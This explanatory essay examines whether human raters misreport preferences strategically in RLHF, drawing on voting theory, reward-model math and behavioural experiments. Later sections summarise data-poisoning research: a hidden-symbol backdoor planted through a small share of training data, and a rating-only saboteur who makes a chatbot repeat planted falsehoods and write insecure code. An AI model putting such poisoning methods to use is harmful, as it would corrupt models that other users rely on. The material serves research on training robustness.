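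Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that a rater's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features. In their model, a question is a prompt with two possible answers, and the finished model picks between them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Developers pool all raters' comparisons and fit one set of scores. As in the Borda proof, the fit settles when the comparisons' pushes on the scores balance. They show that, over the whole mix of questions, every person then gets exactly the benefit they would get if a rater drawn at random for each question chose the answer.

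If raters also always pick the answer they prefer, with no noise, this becomes what Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. Each question has its own vote, and a vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Raters gain nothing from a false vote, because it can only move that question's result away from the answer they prefer. If every rater has the same chance of being drawn on each question, the rule is a random dictatorship, the lottery that Gibbard exempted from his theorem. Honesty is best even if raters don't know those chances, as long as their reports don't affect the chances.

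This protection can reduce overall welfare. Suppose one rater in ten prefers X to Y with a strength of 10, and the other nine prefer Y with a strength of 1 each. X is better overall, by 10 to 9, but the lottery picks Y nine times in ten, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case. They also estimated real people's preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. In these data the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because lopsided cases like this one did not arise. This is some evidence that the 1/k result is too pessimistic for ordinary disagreements. However, the study measured the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule on estimated preferences, and did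 not test whether people lie.

The exact result in the limiting case holds only when the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Training a large language model usually changes its internal representations as well, so it does not meet these conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to an approximation when training changes how a model represents answers, or when the features miss something people care about.

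The mix of questions in training must also match the mix that users later ask, which Wojtowicz and colleagues concede developers may not know. A mismatch can make lying worthwhile even when everything else is ideal. Suppose a reward model is fitted to the comparisons from the earlier example with three raters and four answers. When all three raters are honest, the model picks B over A one time in three. After the third rater falsely picks C and D over A, it picks B over A 61% of the time, although nobody has changed their choice between A and B. If users ask about all six pairs equally often, the liar loses more on the questions involving C and D than they gain on the choice between A and B. If users only ask the model to choose between A and B, the liar gains without losing anything.

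Raters' choices are also noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater always gains by exaggerating. Someone whose preference would lead them to pick an answer 73% of the time does better to pick it 88% of the time, and better still to pick it every time. It isn't clear that this should count as lying. If the rater sometimes picks the wrong answer because they misread it, then picking their preferred answer every time is just being careful. But if they waver because they hardly care, consistent choices overstate how much they care. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude corrections made after the fact from their definition of misreporting, to keep manipulation separate from the correction of noise.

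When raters have strong preferences, the gap between noisy RLHF and the strategyproof lottery is small. Wojtowicz and colleagues' bound on this gap shrinks exponentially with the strength of each rater's weakest preference. One near-tie among a million questions makes the bound useless, although the gap might still be tiny.

The most serious mismatch comes from the last step of training. The result describes a model that gives each answer about as often as raters choose it. Developers usually go further and train the language model to favour high-scoring answers, and at a high β it almost always gives the answer with the higher score, even if raters favoured that answer only narrowly. Suppose the third rater values B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, and users ask about all six pairs equally often. The rater's average benefit from the model's choices is then:

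| | Third rater honest | Third rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses with the fitted probabilities | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Model always chooses the higher-scoring answer | 2.17 | 2.33 |

The lie that leaves the rater worse off under the fitted probabilities helps the rater when the model always picks the higher-scoring option, because it puts B above A and otherwise keeps the order the rater wanted. A model trained at a high β is therefore much closer to the manipulable Borda count than to the lottery.

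## The views that misreporting does more harm or less harm in AI training

The voting findings apply to AI training only as far as training resembles an election, and Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the ways it does not. In the elections that theorists usually study, every voter ranks a fixed list of candidates, and the rule picks a winner. In RLHF, the candidates are pairs of a prompt and an answer, and their number is unlimited. Each rater compares a few answers, only a few raters see any given answer, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which answers. The outcome is a function that can score any answer, including answers nobody rated.

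Dai and Fleisig conclude that strategyproofness is "a less pressing concern" in training because there are so many alternatives and the outcome is a set of scores rather than a single winner. They also suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems among raters than strategic misreporting.

A long list of alternatives does not by itself protect a voting rule from strategic voting. *Asymptotic Collusion-Proofness of Voting Rules* (2013) proves that, with a fixed number of voters and every ranking equally likely, the Borda count does not become strategyproof as the number of candidates grows. A voter who moves a rival from second place to last takes away two points when there are four candidates and 98 when there are 100. Raters who see only a few pairs have less scope to do this, because they cannot rank an answer below everything else,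 but that protection comes from the sparse sampling rather than from the number of answers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly to the scores, because it requires a single winner. But raters can still gain by misreporting when there is no winner, as the rater who reported 0 did in the earlier example of three raters scoring one answer.

### Why a false rating might do more harm

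An elected mayor governs roughly the people who were entitled to vote, but a model serves everyone who uses it, and its raters may be a small group who are not typical of those users. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters represent the people the model is meant to serve, but warn that some could still misreport systematically to reinforce narratives they favour. A ballot also counts in only one contest, whereas a developer can reuse a rater's comparison to train the next model.

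Training can then amplify distortions in the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't, optimizing against those scores makes the model agree more often than before training. They studied biased raters rather than dishonest ones, but the training algorithm treats both kinds of ratings the same way. Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and the starting model gives both equally often. If some of the raters who lean toward A start picking it every time, A's share of the choices might rise to 52%. The formula from the first section then gives A a lead of 0.08, and at β = 10 the model gives A 69% of the time.

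AI training also has no election day after which misreporting is pointless. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, modelled a group that can see a model during training and choose new data at every step. Such a group can steer the model to any target, as long as the rest of the data does not counteract it too strongly along the way. Ordinary raters have far less access, because they see a new version only when the developer releases it or shows them its answers.

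### Dilution

The most common reason for expecting less harm is that each rater is one among a great many. Hardt and colleagues write that one person on a large platform contributes a vanishing fraction of the data and is "largely powerless" to change the model in a systematic way. Coordinated groups can have more effect, and Dai and Fleisig cite the same work in a footnote for the claim that about 10% of raters would have to coordinate to affect a model substantially.

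The experiments are less reassuring than that. Hardt and colleagues trained a language model on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. A simulated group inserted an unusual symbol into its members' résumés and relabelled them with a chosen skill, to make the model predict that skill for any résumé with the symbol. This worked consistently with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5% of the data. The 10% figure comes from a harder version in which the group could alter the text but not the labels, and it refers to 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, or between 1% and 5% of all the résumés. There, the group could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but could not reliably make it the top one.

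Their theory explains why so few people are enough. If the model fits its data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the symbol. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains it, a group that supplies 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. The total number of résumés does not appear in the formula. Applied to feedback, this suggests that a million ratings of cooking advice may do little to dilute a hundred ratings on a local land dispute. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) even concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to groups. Members can pool their data to work out which strategy will succeed, and a group that makes up the same share of a larger platform has more data to pool.

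Résumés are an imperfect stand-in for ratings. A chatbot user who writes the prompt and rates the answer controls both the text and the label, as the group in the first experiment did. A paid rater usually controls only the label. Hardt and colleagues did not run that case, but they did prove a result about it: a group that changes only labels can make a model ignore a feature, if the feature matters little to begin with. If the feature changes the probability of any label by 1 percentage point on average, a group with 10% of the data can make the model ignore it in at least 82% of cases. (Other researchers have falsified preference data directly.)

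People who want to plant a symbol must agree on which one to use, but people who share a political view may be able to push a chatbot toward it without coordinating, because they can all exaggerate in the same direction.

Organized groups also have trouble recruiting. In Hardt and colleagues' model, joining has a cost c, a member's benefit is the group's level of success S, and a non-member gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and non-members get half the benefit, S must exceed 0.2. If they get 95% of it, S must exceed 2, which is impossible because S is at most 1. A shared AI model is close to the second case, since people who want a more conservative chatbot get one whether or not they helped. But a dishonest click takes hardly more effort than an honest one, and lowering c to 0.01 would bring the threshold back to 0.2.

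### What developers do with the ratings

Developers can choose which prompts people rate, whom they hire, which ratings they discard and how much weight the others get, whereas election officials must count every valid ballot. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026), a study of how people misreport when their reports are averaged, notes that practitioners often modify an average instead of replacing it. Figure skating, for example, drops extreme scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe similar ideas for training. Hao and Duan's method takes raters' feedback in sequence, estimates who is most accurate and adjusts each rater's weight to match. Other methods assume that someone has corrupted a certain fraction of the data and limit the damage.

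These defences work best where there is a right answer. On a contested question, the rater judged most accurate may only be the one who agrees most with the others. A filter that drops unusual ratings would remove sincere minorities along with liars, and would miss a liar whose false reports match a common opinion. Filtering also makes each lie that gets through less diluted by other ratings. If a developer cuts a million ratings to the 10,000 that seem most reliable, each remaining rating, honest or not, counts for 100 times as much. Raters seldom know which filters a developer uses, which may deter some of them from lying.

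### Personalized models

Personalization would remove much of the motive for lying, because raters misreport when they want different things from the same model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. A model that treats everyone alike gives an average benefit of 1/2, however it mixes the two answers. A model that can tell the types apart gives every user a benefit of 1, and a user who pretends to be the other type gets the answer they don't want.

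Chatbots with user accounts have some of the information this requires, such as custom instructions, settings and saved memories. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that uses such information to serve many overlapping groups at once, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They measured how much more each group would have benefited from the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. For the worst-served group, this gap averaged 8%, compared with 28% for a method that ignores groups. They simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so no one had a chance to lie. They also proved that personalization cannot improve the worst-case guarantee when the information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

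Even with personalization, users share a starting model. The method keeps every group's model within a fixed distance of it, much as ordinary RLHF penalizes drift. For the same two types of user, suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. With a distance limit of 0.1, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), each type can get its favourite answer at most 72% of the time. If the starting model instead gives the first answer 80% of the time, the first type can get its favourite 95% of the time and the second type only about 40%. Users therefore still have conflicting interests in what the starting model is. If developers used earlier feedback to build it, users had a reason to misreport in that feedback.

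Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must affect all users. A developer can give one person short answers and another long ones. But people may also disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone find a stranger's home address. A person who thinks it should refuse cares mainly about what it does for other people, so a personal version that refuses gives them almost nothing of what they want. Their reason to exaggerate is as strong as it would be without personalization, and perhaps stronger if this is one of the few questions left to a common vote. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization can reinforce people's existing views, and that some researchers want to limit it. Any such limit would also apply to all users.

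### A small chance of deciding, or a certain but tiny effect

Large numbers weaken ballots and ratings in different ways. In a majority vote between two options, one person's ballot matters only if everyone else splits exactly in half. If a million other voters are each equally likely to choose either option, the probability of this is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0008$$

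or one in 1,250. In every other case the ballot changes nothing. The figure also depends heavily on how close the contest is. If each of the others has a 51% chance of choosing the first option, the probability of a tie falls to around one in 10⁹⁰.

Suppose a developer averages a million ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. A rater who changes a 6 to a 0 is certain to lower the average by six millionths, whatever the other raters report. The expected effect is smaller than in the evenly split election, where a ballot has a 0.0008 chance of deciding the result, but it does not depend on a close contest.

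A tactical voter has to know which candidates are in contention, and even then their vote usually doesn't change the result, whereas a rater whose report goes into an average needs to know only whether the average will be above or below their own view. Exaggerating more also moves the average further, so a rater in a large group gains most by reporting a value at the end of the scale. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* describes extreme exaggeration as inevitable in such games and proves that these games always have an equilibrium, a set of reports that no one can improve on alone.

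In the earlier example with true ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater's lie lowers the average from 5 to 4. If the other two respond by raising their reports to 9, the average is (0 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6. Those two now have the average they want, and the first rater cannot go below 0, so nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The average is now further from the first rater's 3 than if everyone had been honest. In a large group, misreporting may change the average less than it changes the individual ratings. If 60% of raters believe an answer deserves a 3 and 40% a 7, the honest average is 4.6. If they all report the nearer end of the scale, the average is 4.0, but the developer sees only zeros and tens.

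Economists who study large markets call a procedure strategyproof in the large if the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks toward zero as the number of participants grows (*Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, 2019). An average of ratings meets this standard. But *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that such guarantees assume people will settle for a nearly optimal strategy, and that honesty may not be optimal for any of them. Almost everyone can gain a tiny amount by lying in a large average, whereas no lie helps anyone in a large plurality election with a clear winner. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) treats even such tiny gains as a problem, and shows how to make some voting rules that are nearly strategyproof in large electorates fully strategyproof.

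Whether tiny gains from lying matter depends on how much effort lying takes and how many people share the same motive. Having more raters reduces what each one gains by lying, but the total effect stays the same if the same share of them lie in the same direction. If one rater in ten reports 5 points too low, the average falls by half a point, whether there are a thousand raters or a million.

Real training combines the two kinds of influence. The reward model behaves somewhat like an average, because every comparison affects the scores. But at a high β, the finished model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, so a small change in the scores has little effect unless two answers are nearly tied, when it can change which one the model usually gives.

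### Four factors of harm

Several of these arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the harm from misreporting, which can be split into four factors: how many people misreport, how far each report moves the model, how widely the effect spreads, and how long it lasts. The factors roughly multiply, though this is a way to sort the arguments and not an established formula. A few false reports whose effects spread widely and last for years can therefore do more harm than millions that barely change the model. The product overstates the harm when false reports push the model in opposite directions, and it does not account for the occasional lie that leaves people better off.

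Dilution and filtering mostly concern how far each report moves the model. Personalization reduces the number of people with a reason to misreport and can confine the effect to a smaller group. The reuse of old ratings makes the effect last longer. Each of the four differences between training and an election changes at least two factors:

| Difference from an election | Factors it changes | Reason |
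|---|---|---|
| A model generalizes from the reports | How widely the effect spreads; how far each report moves the model | One report can change the scores of answers nobody rated, and counts for more where few people rated anything similar |
| Feedback is continuous and repeated | How long the effect lasts; how many misreport | Later reports can undo a lie or add to it, and raters may learn whether lying works |
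| Raters don't know the aggregation rule | How many misreport; how far each report moves the model | A profitable lie is harder to find, and developers can filter or reweight reports without telling anyone |
| Raters don't know what others report | How many misreport; how far each report moves the model | Raters have to guess whether a lie is necessary and how much to exaggerate |

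## Whether people change their feedback when they know it trains an AI

The most direct evidence on how many people misreport comes from experiments in which people bargained over small sums of money or listened to songs, rather than rating a chatbot's answers. Researchers varied what participants believed about the AI that would learn from them, then checked whether their choices changed.

### Turning down money to teach an AI

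In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool recruited 217 people online to respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 from a $10 pot. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the responders that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. They told the control group nothing about training.

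Responders who thought they were training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers classed as unfair, than other responders did. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. The test statistics imply that the groups differed on unfair offers by about 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group typically vary), a modest difference that left the groups overlapping heavily.

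Rejecting an offer also cost very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each responder 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting $2 therefore cost 10 cents if that round was picked, or 0.4 cents on average. The rate in the later session would be 15%, so a responder who taught the AI to make better offers might have earned the money back.

Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 339 people to test whether people were only trying to raise their own future bonus. They told one group that it would later face the AI it was training, and another that only other people would face it. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.62 and 0.69 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other.

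Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five experiments, whether or not people could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited people to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

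### A false preference or a sincere wish

Suppose a responder would accept $2 if the choice weren't used to train an AI, but rejects it to teach the AI to make fairer offers. The rejection would mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept, because the responder prefers $2 to nothing. But for a developer who wants an AI that makes offers people consider fair, it may be more informative than a choice made without trying to influence the AI.

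In AI training, the question "Which answer do you prefer?" can mean which answer the user enjoyed more or which one they want the model to give. A chatbot user might enjoy a flattering answer but pick the blunt one because they think a chatbot shouldn't flatter people. Their choice misrepresents what they enjoyed but sincerely expresses how they want the model to behave. If enough users had chosen this way, they would have counteracted the flattery that OpenAI's thumbs-up signal helped to produce in 2025.

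A responder may also exaggerate by rejecting a $4 offer they consider acceptable, hoping to push the AI toward $5. In the second experiment, people who were training an AI accepted fewer $4 offers than the control group, although earlier researchers had classed $4 as fair. The people training the AI may have been exaggerating, or they may have thought that an AI should always split the money evenly. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did not ask people about their motives or strategies.

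Kool, one of the researchers, doubts that people were planning ahead. He suggested in the university's account that the training may have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. People kept rejecting unfair offers after the AI stopped learning, which fits this explanation, since someone who rejected money only to influence the AI would have had no reason to continue. The webcam icon may also have made people feel watched and more inclined to act on principle.

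Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested for planning by reversing the AI's role. In three experiments, people trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, either their own or other participants'. A responder who wanted as much money as possible would accept unfair offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. But people rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. This is evidence against selfish planning, but people may still have planned to spread a norm of fairness, since an AI that rejects unfair offers enforces that norm.

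### Awareness and influence

The reminders in these experiments were hard to miss, whereas a chatbot company's notice about training is usually in a help page or privacy policy. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some people choose whether to join the AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most joined, and most did not read the information. Those who joined without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading longer notices as short ones, and their behaviour changed in about the same way.

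People chose whether to read, so those who did may already have cared more about how AI systems behave. Even so, the result suggests that many thumbs-up clicks come from users who aren't thinking about training. Paid raters, by contrast, know that a developer has hired them to produce training data.

People also seem to respond to how much influence they have and whether the result will affect them. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the dictator game, where one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. People's choices trained an algorithm whose decisions would affect later participants. Those who knew this were more generous, but only when the algorithm could also harm them. By contrast, in the second experiment by Treiman and colleagues, people acted the same way whether the AI would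 face them or only others. One possible reason is that dictators pay for generosity out of their own share, whereas responders who reject a bad offer give up less than a cent on average and get to punish the proposer.

In a later experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decision mattered to the trained algorithm. When responsibility was spread across many people, participants showed less concern for others, and the resulting models favoured selfish decisions. If this holds for chatbots, having many raters reduces both the number of people who try to teach the model something and the effect each of them has. The comparison is imperfect because a selfish choice in such a game earns money, which becomes the main consideration once the choice has little influence on the algorithm. A chatbot user earns nothing by rating honestly, so losing influence gives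 them no comparable reason to stop rating strategically.

### Adjusting feedback to a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied feedback closer to the kind that AI companies collect. They built a music player on which people could like, dislike, skip or replay songs, and recruited 750 people online. They kept 657 after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

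Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another third that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song, and gave the rest no information. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

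People who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. The group with no information fell in between, about three songs from each. Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, because those who heard about listening time cut back on likes, which nobody had mentioned to them. The average time people spent on each song did not change significantly.

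Promising people recommendations also led them to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3 more songs within the first five seconds and spend less time on each song. People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for the rest. Frequent users probably have more to gain from good recommendations, so this difference fits the idea that people were trying to influence the algorithm.

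Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence that information about the algorithm had the most effect on people who expected recommendations, as it should if people adjust their feedback to get better songs. People who expected no recommendations adjusted their likes about as much as people who expected them, so some of the first group may just have been trying to give the algorithm what they thought it needed.

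The extra likes aren't necessarily false, either. A listener who usually clicks "like" on one in three of the songs they enjoy could start clicking it on all of them without misreporting anything. The experiment shows that feedback depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that feedback was insincere because they could not observe which songs people enjoyed.

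### Nearly half say they do it elsewhere

The clearest examples of misreporting come from the survey that followed. Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them, and gave examples such as liking a song just to see similar ones. One participant had done this during the study to get more punk music: "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Another sometimes withheld a like from a song they enjoyed to keep similar artists from filling their feed. A third clicked "like" on YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, so that the site could not infer their tastes.

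The researchers asked ChatGPT to sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The standard deviation of the 47% figure was 19 percentage points, so what counted as strategic varied widely between sessions. The question also suggested the behaviour to people before asking whether they did it. Cen and colleagues caution that the answers may not represent the general population. Some of the tactics people described did not involve false feedback, such as browsing privately, keeping several accounts, and searching for a product so that advertisements for it would appear.

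These people misreported to personalized systems even though, as argued earlier, users have little reason to lie to a system that serves only them. They expected the algorithm to give too much weight to a click, so they clicked in whatever way they thought would get them the right recommendations. A chatbot that remembers its user's reactions could prompt the same behaviour. Someone who likes one joke might withhold a thumbs-up for fear of getting jokes in every answer.

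People have less motive to give false feedback to a shared model. A false like on a music service changes the user's own recommendations, perhaps within minutes, while a false rating of a chatbot's answer may have no effect the user notices. Cen and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate how often people would misreport to a shared chatbot.

### Raters compared with voters

The 47% is not directly comparable with the usual estimates of tactical voting, which are much lower. Political scientists usually find that well under a fifth of voters in plurality elections desert their favourite, but those estimates count people who cast an insincere ballot in one election. Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever act strategically, so someone who once liked a mediocre song for strategic reasons counts, even if the rest of their feedback is sincere. The equivalent figure for voters would be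 the share who have ever voted tactically.

Voters also have fewer opportunities to act strategically. Someone whose favourite is one of the two front-runners in a plurality election has no reason to vote for anyone else, even if they would be willing to in other circumstances. Users of a recommendation system can almost always steer it a little with a misleading click. A fairer comparison would use the share of individual ratings that are insincere, which neither the survey nor the experiment measures.

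The bargaining experiments also don't show what share of people changed their behaviour, because the shift they found in a group's average could mean that a few people changed a lot or that many changed slightly.

### What deployed models' data would have to show

No published study appears to have measured strategic reporting in the preference data behind any deployed language model. The best-known case of people deliberately teaching a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users taught it to write racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay shows that people will coordinate to corrupt a system that learns directly from them, but these users were closer to saboteurs than to strategic raters, and they influenced Tay through conversation instead of ratings.

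Misreported preferences would be hard to detect, because developers see only what raters report, not what they prefer. A rater may not even have a settled preference to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many raters form an opinion on the spot, especially about values. In the two RLHF datasets studied, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' errors leaned in particular directions, so a developer who treated any consistent lean as a sign of strategy would wrongly suspect many raters who were only unsure.

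In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who miss a swap are unlikely to have chosen strategically. This is some evidence that strategic reporting is rare in ordinary comparisons of unfamiliar text, though people may care much more about answers on abortion or immigration.

Wu also corrupted some of the comparisons used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, but the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. A developer relying on that measure could therefore miss a lot of misreporting.

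Examining the finished model would not show whether raters misreported strategically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that psychological strain among annotation workers also skews their ratings, and describes a way to look for the resulting pattern in a model's answers. The paper acknowledges that this audit can find the pattern but not its cause. Tracing a bias to its source requires data on individual raters or experiments on how people rate. The same applies to strategic misreporting, and the developers hold most of the data on individual raters.

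## Whether a false report spreads beyond the question it answered

A rating of one chatbot answer can change how the model answers other questions, whereas an election for mayor decides only who becomes mayor. A false report can therefore worsen the model's answers to questions the rater never rated. Raters can also have a reason to lie that voters in a single contest don't have, which is to influence those other answers.

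### How one report moves other scores

A reward model does not store a separate score for each answer. It computes every score from the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so a change that fits one comparison better also alters other scores. The size of the effect is easiest to see when an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B, and the model had given that choice a probability of p. One training step then raises the lead of another answer C over another answer D by

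$$\eta\,(1-p)\sum_j \big(\phi_j(A)-\phi_j(B)\big)\big(\phi_j(C)-\phi_j(D)\big)$$

where φⱼ(A) is the value of A's j-th feature and η is the size of the step. The sum is large when C differs from D in the same respects as A differs from B, and zero when the two differences have nothing in common.

Suppose A is a blunt film review and B a polite one, while C is a blunt assessment of a politician and D a polite one. If the model has a single feature for bluntness, equal to 1 in blunt answers and 0 in polite ones, the sum is 1, and a vote for the blunt review counts equally toward bluntness about politicians. If the model has one feature for bluntness about films and another for bluntness about politicians, the sum is 0, and the vote has no effect on bluntness about politicians. A neural network learns its features during training, and those it uses for different topics usually overlap in part.

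Developers need ratings to affect the scores of unrated answers, since nobody can rate every answer. But this spreading can go wrong even when every rater is honest. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that shared parameters can make a reward model contradict a preference that every rater holds. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on an answer's length, and can only rise or fall with it. Raters compare answers of one, two and ten paragraphs, and they all like ten paragraphs best, then one, then two. The score can't fit all three comparisons. A rising score fits the two with the biggest differences in length, so the model ends up scoring two paragraphs above one.

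### A reason to lie about something one doesn't care about

Suppose ten raters score two questions on a scale from −1 to +1. Question A is whether a chatbot should add warnings to answers about medicines, and question B is whether it should add them to answers about power tools. The model averages all 20 reports into a single weight and adds warnings to both kinds of answer if that weight is positive. Nine raters mildly dislike warnings and report −0.1 on each question. The tenth rater's true views are +1 on A and 0 on B.

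If everyone is honest, the weight is

$$\frac{18 \times (-0.1) + 1 + 0}{20} = -0.04$$

and the model never adds warnings. If the tenth rater falsely reports +1 on B, the weight becomes

$$\frac{18 \times (-0.1) + 1 + 1}{20} = +0.01$$

and the model adds warnings to both kinds of answer. The tenth rater has already given A the highest possible score and can't exaggerate there. They can push the weight further only through B, and since they don't care about power tools, the lie costs them nothing.

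If the model has a separate average for each question, honest reports give A an average of (9 × (−0.1) + 1) / 10 = +0.01 and B an average of −0.09. The tenth rater gets warnings about medicines without lying and has no reason to misreport on B.

If each rater's true score is also the benefit they get from warnings on that question, the results compare as follows:

| | Warnings about medicines | Warnings about power tools | Tenth rater's benefit | Other nine raters' benefit | Total |
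|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, all honest | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One weight, tenth rater lies | Yes | Yes | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Separate averages, all honest | Yes | No | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The shared weight does slightly worse than separate averages even when everyone is honest, because it cannot represent someone who wants warnings in one place and not the other. The guarantee of honest feedback by Wojtowicz and colleagues can fail when, as here, the model's features miss something a rater cares about. The lie makes the shared weight do much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar lie in their worst-case theorem, where one rater exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

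Separate averages remove the reason to lie about B, but a rater can still gain by lying about A. One of the other nine raters could stop the warnings about medicines by reporting −0.3 on A instead of −0.1, which would lower A's average to −0.01. The example also depends on a close balance. If the nine raters reported −0.2 on each question, the tenth rater's lie would raise the shared weight only from −0.13 to −0.08, and the model still wouldn't add warnings.

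Raters have this motive only if they expect the model to generalize from their ratings. Some users of recommendation systems clearly do. In the study by Cen and colleagues, one listener marked a Blink-182 song they hated as liked in order to get other songs recommended. Chatbot users have less evidence of this effect, since they rarely see how rating one answer affects the next.

### What one user's ratings can do

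The best evidence that feedback from a single user can spread comes from *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025). They simulated a saboteur who, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and rate the answers but could not write the answers or edit the training data. The saboteur wanted the model to state falsehoods or write insecure code when other people later asked it ordinary questions.

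Hillel and colleagues used two open 7-billion-parameter models and mainly report results for one, Zephyr-7B-beta. In the standard experiment, the model trained on 2,000 rated examples, with 10% from the saboteur and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a reward model.

To find out the most that false feedback could achieve, Hillel and colleagues also gave a saboteur direct access to the training data to insert false examples. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Without this access, the effect was weaker. The model's rate of choosing a false claim about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to 51% in one version of the experiment and to 65% in another.

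A model can more easily pick a planted claim from multiple-choice options than produce it without being shown it. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about imaginary animals or fake financial news, the model gave its old answers, even when the saboteur supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. The planted claims appeared only when the saboteur supplied half of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. By contrast, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended coding tasks after the standard 2,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model toward something it already does than to teach it a new concept that contradicts what it knows.

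Most strategic raters would want the easier kind of change, which is more of something the model can already produce, such as shorter answers or a harder line on crime. Their reports may therefore spread more like the insecure code than like the imaginary animal, though nobody appears to have tested this with raters' actual preferences.

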